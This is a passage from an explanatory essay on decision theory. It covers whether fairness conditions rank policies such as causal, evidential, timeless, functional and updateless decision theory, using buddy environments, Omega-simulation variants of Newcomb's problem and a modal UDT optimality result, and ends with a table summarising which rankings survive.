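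However, buddy environments are also fair. They reward or punish the agent for a single action, regardless of how the agent chose it. A causal theorist, an evidential theorist and someone who tossed a coin all receive the same reward if they take the same action.

Every ordinary environment also meets the condition on outcomes, because by definition it responds only to the history and the latest action. The punishing environment in the dogmatic prior contains a program for some policy, but uses it only to check the agent's actions. So the class in which Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal consists entirely of problems that meet the condition. The reversals between pairs of policies also use only such problems, so restricting the comparison to them removes no reversals.

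Requiring accurate beliefs removes the reversals, because every agent then has the right prior. An agent that knows it is in a particular buddy environment takes the rewarded action under all three theories. If it knows only the correct weights of several ordinary environments, all three maximise the same average, provided that its acts are correlated only with their own effects. The theories tie in both cases, and fairness can strictly rank procedures only in problems where something is correlated with the act without being caused by it, such as a prediction.

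### Fair problems that defeat a chosen theory

Even problems with predictors don't give a complete ranking, because someone can put a copy of a decision theory into the problem without breaking the fairness rule. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, does this to timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that also recommends one box. *Problematic Problems for TDT* compares three cases, in which Omega is the usual name for the predictor:

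| Case | What Omega does | A TDT agent earns | A causal agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Leaves the opaque box empty if the player runs TDT, and fills it otherwise | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Simulated one-boxer | Fills the opaque box if a simulated TDT agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Ten boxes | Puts 1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to pick | 100,000 on average | 1,000,000 |

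Discrimination is clearly unfair, because Omega inspects the player's algorithm. In the other two cases, Omega fills the boxes without looking at the player, and anyone who makes the same choice gets the same money. With the simulated one-boxer, a TDT agent treats its choice as linked to the simulation's, so it takes one box. Every other agent can work out that the box is full and take both. With ten boxes, the best a TDT agent can do is pick each with equal probability. Omega then breaks the tie by putting the money in box 1, where every other agent finds it.

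Commenters on the post disputed the fairness of these cases. One pointed out that a variant of TDT with some irrelevant difference could take both boxes and win, since Omega didn't simulate that variant. But the variant would lose in a problem that simulates it. The post's defender added that variants which treat one another as unrelated would also fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter observed that every other agent knows it is not the simulation, whereas the TDT agent doesn't. This difference in information is real, but it comes from the theory the agent runs, and the fairness rule depends only on behaviour.

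A variant in the comments treats the two theories more evenly. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and averages 501,000 dollars, while the TDT agent takes one and averages 500,000. If the causal theory recommended one box, its followers would average 1,000,000 dollars, because the simulated causal agent would take one box too. If TDT recommended two, its followers would average 1,000. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory's followers average 499,000 dollars more if it recommends one box instead of two. The causal theory therefore ranks first by earnings, but TDT ranks first if each theory is compared with the most it could have earned its followers, because TDT reaches that amount and the causal theory falls 499,000 dollars short.

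Functional decision theory has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a functional agent would. The functional agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair, and that one should compare the functional agent's result with a causal agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a causal agent. But they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, or whether an equivalent always exists. Their claim that functional decision theory does best in fair problems therefore depends on a notion of fairness that they haven't yet defined precisely.

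*Identity and quining in UDT*, another LessWrong post, applies the same device to updateless decision theory (UDT). Omega simulates a UDT agent instead of the player, so a UDT agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000 dollars while a causal agent gets 1,001,000. The post suggests judging a theory from the point of view of a programmer choosing which agent to build. If Omega simulates the correct theory, whatever that is, and this theory takes both boxes, Omega will leave the opaque box empty and no agent the programmer could build will earn more than 1,000 dollars. A commenter replied that the correct theory should take one box, since Omega would then fill the opaque box and the theory's follower would get 1,000,000. The post and the commenter agree on the rules but disagree about what the agent could have earned, because the post varies the agent while holding the correct theory's choice fixed,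 and the commenter varies that choice too.

The comments also describe a general method for defeating a theory. Omega runs the theory on the problem and penalises any player who makes the same decision. If the theory is computable and deterministic, players who choose differently do better than its followers. The method fails against a theory that tosses its own coin. With two options, every player matches the simulated choice half the time, whether or not they follow the theory, so nobody does better.

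Omega can respond by running many copies of the player and penalising players whose choices are distributed like the theory's. The post suggests giving all the copies a shared string of random bits that Omega can't see. A critic replied that hiding these bits defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The author answered that this still leaves a wide class of problems, including Newcomb's.

A conditional guarantee is still possible. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves one for modal UDT, a simplified version of updateless decision theory that chooses by searching for proofs about what its acts would lead to. The result covers problems in which a formal system can prove that everyone who takes the same act gets the same outcome, a precise version of the fairness rule. On any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in this formal setting, provided that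 modal UDT's proof system can prove which act the rival takes and what the rival gets. If the problem contains modal UDT itself, the proof system may be unable to prove these facts. The guarantee compares modal UDT with one rival on one problem at a time, and it requires no weights.

### Which rankings survive

| Claim | Does it survive? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy is at least as good as every other in all computable environments | No | Every policy has buddy environments that reward it and punish a rival |
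| One policy beats another under every universal prior | No | The reversal applies to any two deterministic policies that could earn different rewards |
| One policy beats another under every prior in a limited family | Sometimes | Its weighted leads must outweigh its rival's by more than the family's priors can shift them |
| One prior is better than another | Only relatively | Someone must supply the true environment or a further weighting of environments |
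| Worst-case reward ranks policies | Not over all computable environments | The environment that always pays zero ties them, and a shorter list requires a reason for leaving environments out |
| Minimax regret identifies a good policy | Not over all computable environments | It recommends tossing a coin forever |
| Causal, evidential and functional decision theory earn the same | Yes, in some problems | The agents have the same prior, break ties alike, and have acts correlated only with their own effects |
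| Evidential decision theory earns at least as much as causal decision theory against the predictor and anti-predictor | Yes | The agent's weights match the true ones, and each prediction matches the act |
| Either evidential or causal decision theory always earns more, given accurate beliefs | No | Newcomb's problem favours the evidential agent, and the termite letter favours the causal one |
| Restricting attention to fair problems ranks all policies | No | Buddy environments respond only to acts |
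| Some computable theory that always picks a definite act does best on all fair problems | No | A fair problem can simulate the theory and reward a different act |
| A procedure does at least as well as a given rival on a given fair problem | Yes, for modal UDT | It must be able to prove what the rival does and what the rival gets |
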